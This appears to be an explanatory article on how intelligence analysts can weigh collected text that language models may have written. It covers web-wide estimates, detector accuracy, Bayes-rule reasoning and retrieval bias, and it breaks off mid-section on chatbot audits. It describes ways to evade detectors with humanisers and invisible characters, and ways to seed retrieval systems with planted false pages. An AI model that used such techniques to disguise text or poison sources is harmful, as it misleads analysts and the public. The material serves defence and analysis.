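# Intelligence analysis when most collected text may be machine generated

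## How intelligence services use text, and how much of it machines now write

Intelligence analysts examine information that a government has collected, mostly about other states and armed groups, and judge what it means for that government's decisions. Much of it is text, such as newspaper articles, social media posts, ministry statements, stolen documents and private messages. Until late 2022, analysts could assume that people had written nearly all of this text. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write almost none of the text in some channels and about half in others. They write spam and propaganda, and they also draft statements for parliaments and press releases for the United Nations.

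### From a question to a report

The U.S. Intelligence Community's guide *How the IC Works* lists six steps in intelligence work: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. For example, ministers might want to know whether a neighbouring state means to close a strait to shipping. Settling on that question is planning. Collectors then gather relevant material, such as the neighbour's newspapers, its notices to mariners, posts from people in the port towns and messages between naval officers. In processing, specialists decode the messages, translate everything and make it searchable. Analysts compare the items, ask who produced each one and how that person could know, and write a judgement, sometimes with alternative explanations or a warning. The judgement goes to the ministers, whose follow-up questions start the process again.

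Machine-generated text enters at collection and carries through to every later stage. It does the most damage when analysts ask how an author could know something. "Fuel trucks reached the naval base on Tuesday" is useful because someone saw the trucks. A language model that produces the same sentence for a news site did not observe them. It may have reworded a real witness's report, in which case the sentence is true but the analyst can no longer identify the witness. Or it may have invented a plausible detail that nobody reported.

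The volume of text alone also burdens analysts. Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College argues in *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that false material takes as much effort to handle as useful material, and often more.

### Open and intercepted text

Analysts draw open-source intelligence (OSINT) from publicly or commercially available information. Intercepted text consists of private messages or documents that a service obtains without the sender's consent. In the United States most of it comes under signals intelligence, which the National Security Agency collects, processes and reports, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?*.

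For an analyst, intercepts and open sources differ mainly in provenance, the record of where a text came from and who has handled it. A service that taps a line has chosen that line, and it knows the time of a message and usually the account. The analyst may know little more about a web page than its address. Goswami (2026), in *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy*, cites the scholar Philip Davies as saying that web pages and Telegram channels are often "far more opaque in provenance" than sources a service controls, and that hostile control is just as possible.

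Intercepts are also useful because people who think a conversation is private have less reason to perform for outsiders. But a good record of the channel identifies the phone or account, and the words may still have come from somewhere else. For example, an officer may paste a language model's draft into an encrypted chat that the intelligence service trusts as a source.

Goswami estimates that open text has made up around 90% of Western services' raw material since the late 2010s. That figure measures volume, and one intercepted order can be more useful than a million posts. Services depend most on open text for current intelligence, the first reading of an event, because secret reporting takes longer to obtain and vet. Analysts often write these first readings within minutes, so machine-written text from open sources can reach leaders in the reports that are produced fastest and checked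 least.

### Three kinds of machine text

Machine-generated text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, whether or not it is true. Analysts may need to treat two such texts in opposite ways, depending on who is behind them and why they were produced.

Machine-drafted text can still be authentic. If a press officer asks a model for a draft, a minister approves it and the ministry publishes it, the text is the ministry's statement, just as if a speechwriter had written it. Such drafting has become ordinary. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before 2021 and on model-written versions of them, then ran it on newer texts. The share of written statements to the UK Parliament with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% in 2021, when the flags were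 almost certainly false alarms, to 15.5% in the first four months of 2026. Only 2.1% of the 2026 statements looked machine-written when judged as whole texts, which suggests that models more often supply passages than entire statements. The team searched for any disclosure of AI use and found none.

International bodies and companies began using language models earlier. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that models had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in press releases from United Nations country teams by the third quarter of 2024, and up to 24% of the text in corporate releases. The evidence for the US Congress is cruder. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the frequency of unspaced em-dashes in members' press releases more than doubled in 2025 after staying flat for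 four years. Staff turnover after the 2024 election could explain part of the increase, and an unspaced em-dash does not show that any particular release was machine-drafted.

Other machine text is incidental, made without intelligence services or deception in mind. Content farms publish cheap articles in bulk for advertising money. Shops generate product descriptions, spammers generate messages, and website owners use machines to translate their pages into a dozen languages. Such text can be accurate, or wrong through carelessness. It hinders analysts by burying what they need and repeating what they have already read.

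Some machine text is meant to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that covert Russian and Iranian operations had used ChatGPT and fake journalists to plant propaganda in news outlets (CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on its six-point severity scale, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact.

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text, whether it is true, and whether someone means to mislead with it are separate questions, and the answer to one is at best weak evidence on the others. Goswami recalls that British Security Coordination, a covert wartime propaganda unit, placed disinformation in the American press to help draw the United States into the Second World War. The Foreign Office's Information Research Department, its Cold War successor in spirit, also circulated factually correct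 material while concealing its own role.

### How much of the open web machines write

Every estimate of how much text machines write relies on a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Detectors make mistakes on individual texts, but counts over large samples are more reliable if corrected for these errors.

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026, about 490,000 pages in total. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, but that sample includes pages too old to have been written by a chatbot. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release on 30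 November 2022, the share was 35%. That figure describes only pages with a publication date. According to the study's methodology, these make up just 10% to 15% of pages and are not a random sample of the web.

A larger study of the same archive, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher numbers. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. They ran the same open detector, added another for English pages, and used a statistical model to correct for false alarms and misses. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, and that the share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%.

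| Web address ending | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Correcting for missed pages explains only part of the gap. Suppose the detector misses 28% of machine text, roughly its record on one standard English benchmark, and wrongly flags 1% of human text. A raw rate of 10% then becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about two in five of those in the archive, and they set the detector's cut-off differently. Their version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was almost no machine text to find, and 28.5% of bilingual ones, so their estimate depends heavily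 on the correction. The correction also relies mainly on one detector, because the second did little better than chance on real web pages. The true level is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The two studies do agree that commercial sites carry the most machine text and official and university sites the least. The .gov figures need care, however. Pew's 0.8% is five pages out of 669, no more than its detector would flag by mistake. Visokay and colleagues' 5.8% is 4.0 points higher than in December 2021. The .gov domain also belongs to American government bodies, while most analysts outside the United States and nearly all inside it are reading foreign ministries, which publish under their own countries' domains.

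Machine text is also more common on less central websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes the European Union and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained machine text. In the least central group, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, the figure was 27.5%. An analyst looking for the only local account of an incident in a provincial town will often be reading sites in the least central group.

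Estimates of the AI-generated share are higher for new material than for everything online. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples of newly archived English websites from August 2022 to May 2025 and classified about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by the end. The marketing agency Graphite, whose analysis Axios reports in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), looked only at English articles and listicles of at least 100 words. It found that about half of new ones were primarily AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. The share is lower in newspapers. An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which Visokay and colleagues cite, found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found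 that the average share of Reddit users posting machine-generated text peaked at about 2%.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate. A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each site, and fifty people looked them up. The monthly share of claims that the checkers refuted did not rise with the monthly share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27, so chance alone could easily produce it). Three quarters of the American adults they surveyed believed the opposite. The result is only partly reassuring, because the test compares 33 months with one another rather than machine pages with human pages and could miss a modest effect. It also counts only claims that the checkers could refute. An invented report of troop trains at a small station, the sort of claim an intelligence analyst cares about, would probably have ended up under "not enough evidence".

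AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. An analyst who tracks a population's mood by counting cheerful and angry posts could therefore mistake a shift to AI writing tools for a change in mood.

### What nobody has measured

No public study covers intercepted traffic. Services do not publish samples of it, and people may write quite differently in private than they do for the web. The web studies also miss text behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, which excludes many major social platforms. Detectors need passages of some length, so the counts also omit most single posts and comments.

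The share of machine-generated text in languages other than English has barely been measured. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English are machine-generated, but their detector caught only 36% of machine text in the one multilingual test set available to them. That set did not include French, Spanish or Japanese, among others, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the test sets covered. Because the 17.0% is an average over languages that may differ widely, it is almost useless as an estimate for Persian or Korean alone.

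Machine-generated text may therefore make up most of what is collected from some channels. It is already close to a majority of new English-language web articles, but not of the web as a whole, and nobody outside the services knows its share of private messages. A service's holdings are also not a random sample, since they depend on which sites and keywords its collectors chose. A service could measure the machine-generated share of its own holdings with the method Visokay and colleagues used, because it keeps texts from before 2022, and almost anything a detector flags in those must be a false alarm.

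### Base rates and Bayes' rule

These shares matter to an analyst because they determine what the discovery of machine authorship is worth as evidence. The tool for working that out is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

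The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the odds before seeing it, which come from the base rate, or how common the thing is in general. The last term is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds.

If, for illustration, a hostile service planted 1 in 100 articles on a subject, and 90% of the planted articles but only 1% of the honest ones are machine-written, then establishing that an article is machine-written gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds that the article was planted rise from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%, and it deserves a serious investigation.

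Machine authorship was a strong clue while it was rare, but it weakens as honest writers adopt the same tools. If machines write 9% of honest texts, the share in the newspaper audit, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability to about 9%. At 50%, the share Graphite found among new web articles, the ratio is 1.8 and the probability is under 2%, hardly above the 1% the analyst started with. The hostile service behaves the same way in all these cases. The clue may still be useful in a channel where honest machine writing is scarce, so the analyst needs the base rate for that channel, not for the web at large.

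## Checking whether a text was written by a machine

Analysts have to establish that a machine wrote a text before they can weigh that fact as evidence, and they usually use a detector. In 2026 the best detectors make almost no mistakes on several hundred words of unaltered English. They do much worse on short posts, less common languages and text that someone has reworked to hide its origin. A hostile service has good reason to rework the text it plants, so a "human" result is usually weaker evidence than a "machine" result.

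### How detectors work

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually choosing a likely one. Its output therefore tends to look likely to other language models too, while people make odder choices. The detector runs the text through a reference model, notes the probability $p_i$ of each of the $N$ words that actually appear, and computes the perplexity:

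$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If the reference model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A low value suggests a machine.

Some human writing, such as weather bulletins and diplomatic formulas, is also predictable, and a model writing about an obscure subject will use improbable words. Two widely used open detectors try to correct for this. Binoculars divides the perplexity by a second figure, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under a closely related model. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the words on the page with that of the words the model would have predicted in the same places.

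Developers build a trained classifier by collecting texts by people and by models, then adjusting a neural network until it can tell them apart. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero both sort texts into human, machine and mixed. Classifiers do best on the kind of text they were trained on. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five networks on answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT or another model. They matched the lengths of the answers so that the networks could not use length to tell them apart. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing would score 0.5. Every network scored at least 0.994 on the kind of text it was trained on, but all of them did worse on the other collection. No detector in the study stayed accurate across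 both new models and new subjects.

That weakness matters to an intelligence service because it cannot choose the model its adversary uses. Researchers working with the US National Security Agency describe a partial answer in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's research journal, The Next Wave. They trained a network on comments by a million Reddit users to place texts by the same author close together. The network also separated language models' text from people's, though it had not been trained on machine text. When a new model appears, an analyst can generate a few samples with it and measure how close a suspect text lies to them. On models outside its training, the method scored 0.886 on a scale that counts only performance at false-alarm rates below 1%, compared with 0.602 for an off-the-shelf detector. The models in that test, such as GPT-4, are now old.

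The newest method is to ask a leading language model whether a machine wrote the text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same instructions and one document at a time, with no web access. Average accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

### Accuracy on long, unaltered text

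The documents in the main test by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words and came from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts that a model had written entirely. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. The language models were cheaper than Pangram, with one costing about $27 per thousand documents against Pangram's $376.

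However, a service may be unwilling to send an intercept to an outside company, and the models it can run on its own machines are weaker, with the best averaging 83% on prose. Desai and colleagues also found that a model's stated reasons need checking. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that the text was too old to be machine-written. On texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this reasoning.

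Texts from before ChatGPT offer the cleanest test of false alarms. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 10,000 such web documents, and it flagged none. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine texts. The larger sample is much stronger evidence, because zero false alarms in 200 human texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, compared with about 0.03% for zero in 10,000.

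Free detectors can be far worse, as Visokay and colleagues found when they ran an open version of Pangram on old web pages. Results also depend on which labels the user counts as machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. False alarms were rare for the label "AI" but rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

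A detector's score is also easy to misread. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a machine wrote the text, the probability that the author used a machine at some point, or the proportion of the text that looks machine-like. To use the score in Bayes' rule, an analyst instead needs to know how often the detector gives such a score to machine texts and how often to human ones.

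### Rewritten text

A model that rewords a real witness's report produces a text with human content and machine wording. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested this case. They took human texts, had models write on the same topics from scratch, and had the models rewrite both the human and the machine versions. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, the detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91–94% of the text models wrote from scratch, but only 15–31% of the human text models rewrote.

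Commercial classifiers tend to err in the other direction. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written research abstracts after light machine editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. A flag on a witness statement may therefore mean only that the witness, or the newspaper that printed it, used a model to tidy the prose.

Other people rewrite machine text so that detectors will pass it as human, and companies sell tools for this, called "humanisers". In the study of abstracts, fewer than 4% of the machine rewrites remained detectable after humanising. Rajendhran and colleagues found much smaller losses, with Pangram 4's catch rate falling by an average of 4.9 percentage points across the disguises they tested. The difference is probably due as much to the tools as to the detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen,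 2026) examined a public ranking of 11 commercial humanisers, scored by seven commercial detectors. The average probability that the detectors assigned to "human" ranged from 0.13 for the weakest tool to 0.96 for the strongest. An analyst cannot know in advance how strong a tool an adversary has used.

Wang and colleagues also tested detectors on official prose. They had models rewrite 92 passages from US federal agencies in a stereotypical machine style, then passed the results through an open humaniser. With 5% false alarms allowed, four older detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the humanised versions. Jev, a general-purpose model that returns probabilities for a set of options, caught 57%. At its default threshold, though, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-written, so it would be useless as an automatic filter on government statements.

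Disguising a text can damage its content. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11–58%. If someone runs a real report about a convoy through such a tool, the number of vehicles may change, leaving the analyst with a report that is partly true but unreliable.

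Defenders can recover some of the loss. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to produce two extra versions of each text, one that keeps the content and one that keeps the style, and scores them together with the original. On humanised text this improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong existing detector. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) instead scored only machine paraphrases of each text, and AUROC on unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The results likely differ because *Triospect* kept the score of the original text, while the paraphrases in the other experiment overwrote the traces of whoever had written it.

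### Human text made to look machine-written

Shill and Nandi's main finding is that altering human text can make detectors flag it as machine-written. Most earlier tests compared altered machine text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi made the same alterations to both and tested nine detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. One alteration, which inserts invisible characters, led Binoculars to flag 62% of the human documents and another detector to flag 98%. When they gave Fast-DetectGPT a stronger reference model, it became more accurate on unaltered text but flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents.

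A hostile service could use this effect to discredit a genuine leak by circulating a slightly altered copy and letting journalists run it through a detector. Ordinary handling can also cause false alarms, since word processors, web pages and scanning software leave stray characters.

Cleaning the text removes this problem. When Shill and Nandi stripped the invisible characters, the false-alarm rate fell from 98% back to 1%. Their procedure also replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, mostly Cyrillic and Greek, with Latin ones. That repairs English but would garble Russian, so a service needs separate cleaning rules for each script. It should also keep the original file, because hidden characters are a sign that a person or program has processed the text. Cleaning cannot undo changes to the words themselves, and replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' catch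 rate from 74% to 30%.

These nine detectors are open tools, most of them several years old, and the test texts date from 2024. The experiment does not show that the newest commercial detectors fail the same way.

### Short posts and less common languages

A detector combines many weak signals, so it needs a long enough passage. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the share of machine-written texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR, a trained classifier, seemed to improve on short passages, but it also flagged 61% of the human-written 50-word texts.

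Social media posts are often even shorter. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected about 73,500 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. They had two open models write a message in each user's place, given a profile of the user and sometimes the user's earlier posts. Five existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70 AUROC on single messages. A classifier trained on these impersonations scored 0.97 on new messages of the same kind, but the best version scored only 0.72 on posts from actual Twitter bots.

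Language also makes a large difference. On the same messages, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.75 in Russian, 0.63 in Persian and 0.57 in Chinese. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly downloadable detectors on Kazakh text. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and tended to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text. With thresholds set on human Kazakh text, statistical detectors had false alarm rates of only 0.6% to 1.4%, but they missed much of the machine text.

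People writing in a second language also risk being wrongly flagged. Schnell cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Today's leading detectors are far better, but an analyst should still be wary when one flags English prose by a foreign official.

Detectors have to be run on the original, untranslated text. If collectors machine-translate a Persian letter and pass on only the English, the wording will be a machine's even if a person wrote the letter.

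### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, and machines wrote 700 of the 1,000 texts in a collection. The detector flags 630 of the machine texts and 3 of the 300 human texts, so a flagged text has a 99.5% chance (630/633) of being machine-written. It passes 70 machine texts and 297 human ones, so a text that it passes still has a 19% chance (70/367) of being machine-written.

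If the machine texts have been run through a disguising tool that cuts the catch rate to 40%, the detector flags 280 of them and passes 420. A text that passes then has a 59% chance of being machine-written (420 of the 717 that pass).

| Share of machine text | Flagged text is machine-written | Passed text is machine-written | Passed text is machine-written, after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1% | 6% |
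| 35% | 98% | 5% | 25% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |

A flag is 90 times as probable for a machine text as for a human one (a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01), so a flagged text is probably machine-written unless machine text is very rare in the channel. If only 1% of the channel's texts are machine-written, a flagged text is about equally likely to be human or machine.

The detector passes 10% of machine text and 99% of human text as human, so a pass cuts the odds of machine authorship by a factor of about ten (0.10/0.99 ≈ 0.1). Disguise raises the share of machine text that passes to 60%, and a pass then cuts the odds by only about 40% (0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.6). A "human" verdict therefore loses its value as machine text spreads and disguise improves.

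The flag is useful only while false alarms are rare. If someone had altered the human texts so that the detector flagged 62% of them, the rate Shill and Nandi measured for Binoculars, the flag's ratio would fall from 90 to about 1.5.

### Evidence from outside the text

Some methods avoid judging style altogether. Each depends on somebody's cooperation, and the people an analyst most wants to catch can usually withhold it.

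**Signatures.** A ministry can sign a statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the ministry released those exact words. The signature doesn't show who drafted them, but that hardly matters for an official statement. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature is suspicious only when the supposed author normally signs everything. A frightened witness has good reason not to sign.

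A company can watermark its model's output by building in a hidden statistical pattern. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time. About one in 100 million human texts of 200 words would contain at least 140 favoured words by chance. In 20-word posts, the same proportion, at least 14 favoured words, would occur in about one in 17, so detecting a watermark also requires a long enough text.

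Watermarking depends on the model's provider, as Baidya and colleagues note, and The Next Wave adds that users who run a model on their own computers can easily turn it off. Rewording can also remove a watermark. So although a watermark is strong evidence that a machine wrote a text, analysts can conclude little from not finding one.

**Labelling laws.** Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply text generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market. Publishers must also disclose machine-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a military's own propaganda generator. Since September 2025,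 China has required both visible labels and hidden labels in a file's data. Users there can ask for text without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Covert operations have no reason to follow these rules, and a label hidden in a file is lost when someone copies out the words.

**Account data.** A whole account is easier to judge than a single post. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each Twitter account's messages, their best classifier's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.99, and about 20 messages per account were enough to reach 0.97. Those accounts' own posts had revealed that they were bots, so they were easier to detect than a careful operator's accounts would be. Platforms hold better evidence, such as login records, but they have been restricting outside access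 to account data. Operators can also limit what they reveal by posting little from each account.

**Old archives.** Nobody can add machine text to a copy that an independent archive made before 2022. Such copies show how a newspaper or ministry used to write, and a service can use them to measure its detector's false alarms on the sources it reads. Site owners can keep their pages out of archives by blocking archivers. The date on a live page can't replace an archived copy, because Desai and colleagues found supposedly pre-2022 web texts to which someone had later added machine-written summaries.

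The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, describes watermarking and provenance at scale as unresolved problems. It mainly covers images and video, but text is the harder case because anyone can retype it.

### When the answer matters

It rarely matters whether a machine chose the words of a press release. Rajendhran and colleagues gave models outlines taken from people's writing and had them produce the full text. Pangram 4 correctly flagged 92% of the results as machine-written, although every idea had come from the outlines.

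In August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely machine-written. "Of course I used AI," he replied. A detector that Rajendhran and colleagues built to judge ideas separately from wording rated his argument as machine-made too. An editor might care about that, but an analyst reading a minister's statement can treat the minister as committed to it whether or not a machine produced it.

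For a claimed eyewitness account, the analyst needs to know whether a person saw the event. A detector may flag a true account because the witness used a model to translate or polish it. A flag is still a reason to look for the first version in the original language and to ask the witness for details missing from the published text. A pass is even less conclusive, since people can invent accounts without a model.

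The significance of machine writing in a purported private letter depends most on the letter's date. If a letter dated 2019 is long and clearly machine-written in its original language, it is almost certainly a forgery or a later rewrite, because no ordinary correspondent had such a tool then. The same finding about a letter dated 2026 may mean only that the sender drafts with a chatbot, as many officials do. No published test suggests that a detector's result for a three-line message in Persian deserves much weight in either direction.

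Correctly determining whether a machine made an item does not establish whether the event it describes took place. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajirish, northern Tehran. Fact-checkers matched it to the location and called it genuine, while specialists using AI detection tools found signs of manipulation. WITNESS regards the video's authenticity as unresolved, but nobody disputes the strike, because other evidence documented it well.

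## Searching and summarising collected text with language models

A detector checks one text at a time, but an intelligence service collects far more texts than its analysts can open. Software selects which ones they see, and language models increasingly condense those into a few paragraphs. Machine-generated text can change what this software finds, and a summary can keep analysts from noticing the change.

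### From collection to summary

Suppose a service collects 200,000 texts in a day, and an analyst asks whether a neighbouring state is moving fuel to a naval base.

A model first filters the texts and keeps perhaps 20,000 that seem relevant to defence. A fluent machine-written article about the base is easy to recognise as relevant, but a misspelt post about "the big trucks by the school" may be harder, even though its author saw the trucks.

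A second model translates what remains, and the service keeps the originals, which any detector will need.

The analyst's question then goes to a search system, or retriever. Keyword retrievers count matching words and give rare words more weight. Newer ones turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The retriever might return ten texts, sometimes after a language model has re-ranked a longer list.

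Finally, a language model reads the ten texts and writes an answer. The analyst sees one paragraph instead of 200,000 texts, and software has made every choice about which texts to keep.

### Retrievers that favour machine text

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that embedding retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, confirmed the result and then narrowed it. They searched collections that contained both the human passages and a model's rewrite of each one. The first four retrievers they tested all favoured the machine versions. One of them ranked the machine version of the right passage first for 24.7% of questions about scientific claims, and the human version first for 15.3%.

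All four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. Before that training, a retriever called Contriever ranked the human version first more often than the machine version, for 27.7% of questions against 22.7%. Afterwards, it ranked the human version first for 24.0% and the machine version first for 31.0%.

A second team, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), reached the same conclusion with more systems. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* reports tests of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels each favoured machine text on all 14 collections, though sometimes by very little. General-purpose embedding models, which an intelligence service might well buy off the shelf, gave mixed results.

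The team thinks the retriever learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance because the passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. Fluency correlated only slightly with the retrievers' scores (0.033 at most), and Xion and Nejdl found that a related measure, taken inside the retriever, matched relevance about as often as expected by chance. Still, two fixes based on this explanation reduced the bias. One balances the fluency of the training examples, and the other removes the corresponding component from the embeddings. A service can measure the bias in its own system by having a model rewrite a few hundred stored texts and counting how often the rewrite ranks above the original.

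Keyword search has a different weakness. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that keyword retrievers favoured human documents when people had written the queries and machine documents when a model had rephrased them. Many AI assistants reword a question before they search, which favours machine text. Also searching with the analyst's original wording takes almost no extra effort.

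Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how machine-written pages affect search results and the answers generated from them. For each of 1,000 questions, they gathered ten pages from Google and added up to twenty that a small model had written by combining those ten. When machine-written pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 70%. That would satisfy most users, but an analyst who treats ten agreeing pages as independent sources may be counting rewrites of two or three.

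The researchers also tested pages in which a model had swapped names and numbers for plausible false ones. With keyword search, these pages took 19–24% of the top ten places once they made up half or more of the pool. A language model re-ranker kept their share below 0.1% but needed much more computation. A skilled adversary would probably do better than these pages, which took little effort to make.

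### Models' taste in text

Language models also choose between texts when they re-rank results or decide which to cite. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film picked the machine-written one more often than human judges did. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77–95% of the time and people chose it 36% of the time.

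*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 trials to test whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could easily produce, and the study would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. The models seem to favour machine-written text in general. They are also unreliable judges. In the runs that recorded position, the order of the two texts decided a median of 40% of the comparisons.

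This preference for machine-written text may not extend to every kind of writing. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that models judging literary passages without labels chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. Correct labels cut that to 29.8%, and labelling the AI text as human raised it to 64.1%. If a service attaches a detector's verdict to each text before a model summarises the collection, the model may therefore discount a true report that a witness wrote with a chatbot's help.

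Models sometimes favour their own text, as *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found with résumés of equal quality. The largest experiment on search is *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), from the marketing agency Graphite. Druck and Smith had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles and added those articles to the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when they added no articles.

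The simulations exaggerate the speed, because in them nobody else published anything new and two of the three versions guaranteed that the search returned the model's articles. The result also doesn't show whether the model favours text in its own style or text that agrees with its earlier answer, a problem Żatuchin raises about a similar experiment. Either way, if an intelligence service stores model-written summaries in the same database as raw reports, later searches will return the service's own conclusions as evidence. Labelling those summaries and excluding them from search prevents this.

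### Planted material in chatbot answers

Public chatbots work much like the last two steps of the analyst's system, and several groups have tested whether propaganda reaches their answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, to ten chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, disputed NewsGuard's alarming result. The auditors wrote that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions and had counted toward that result some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 questions repeatedly to four chatbots.

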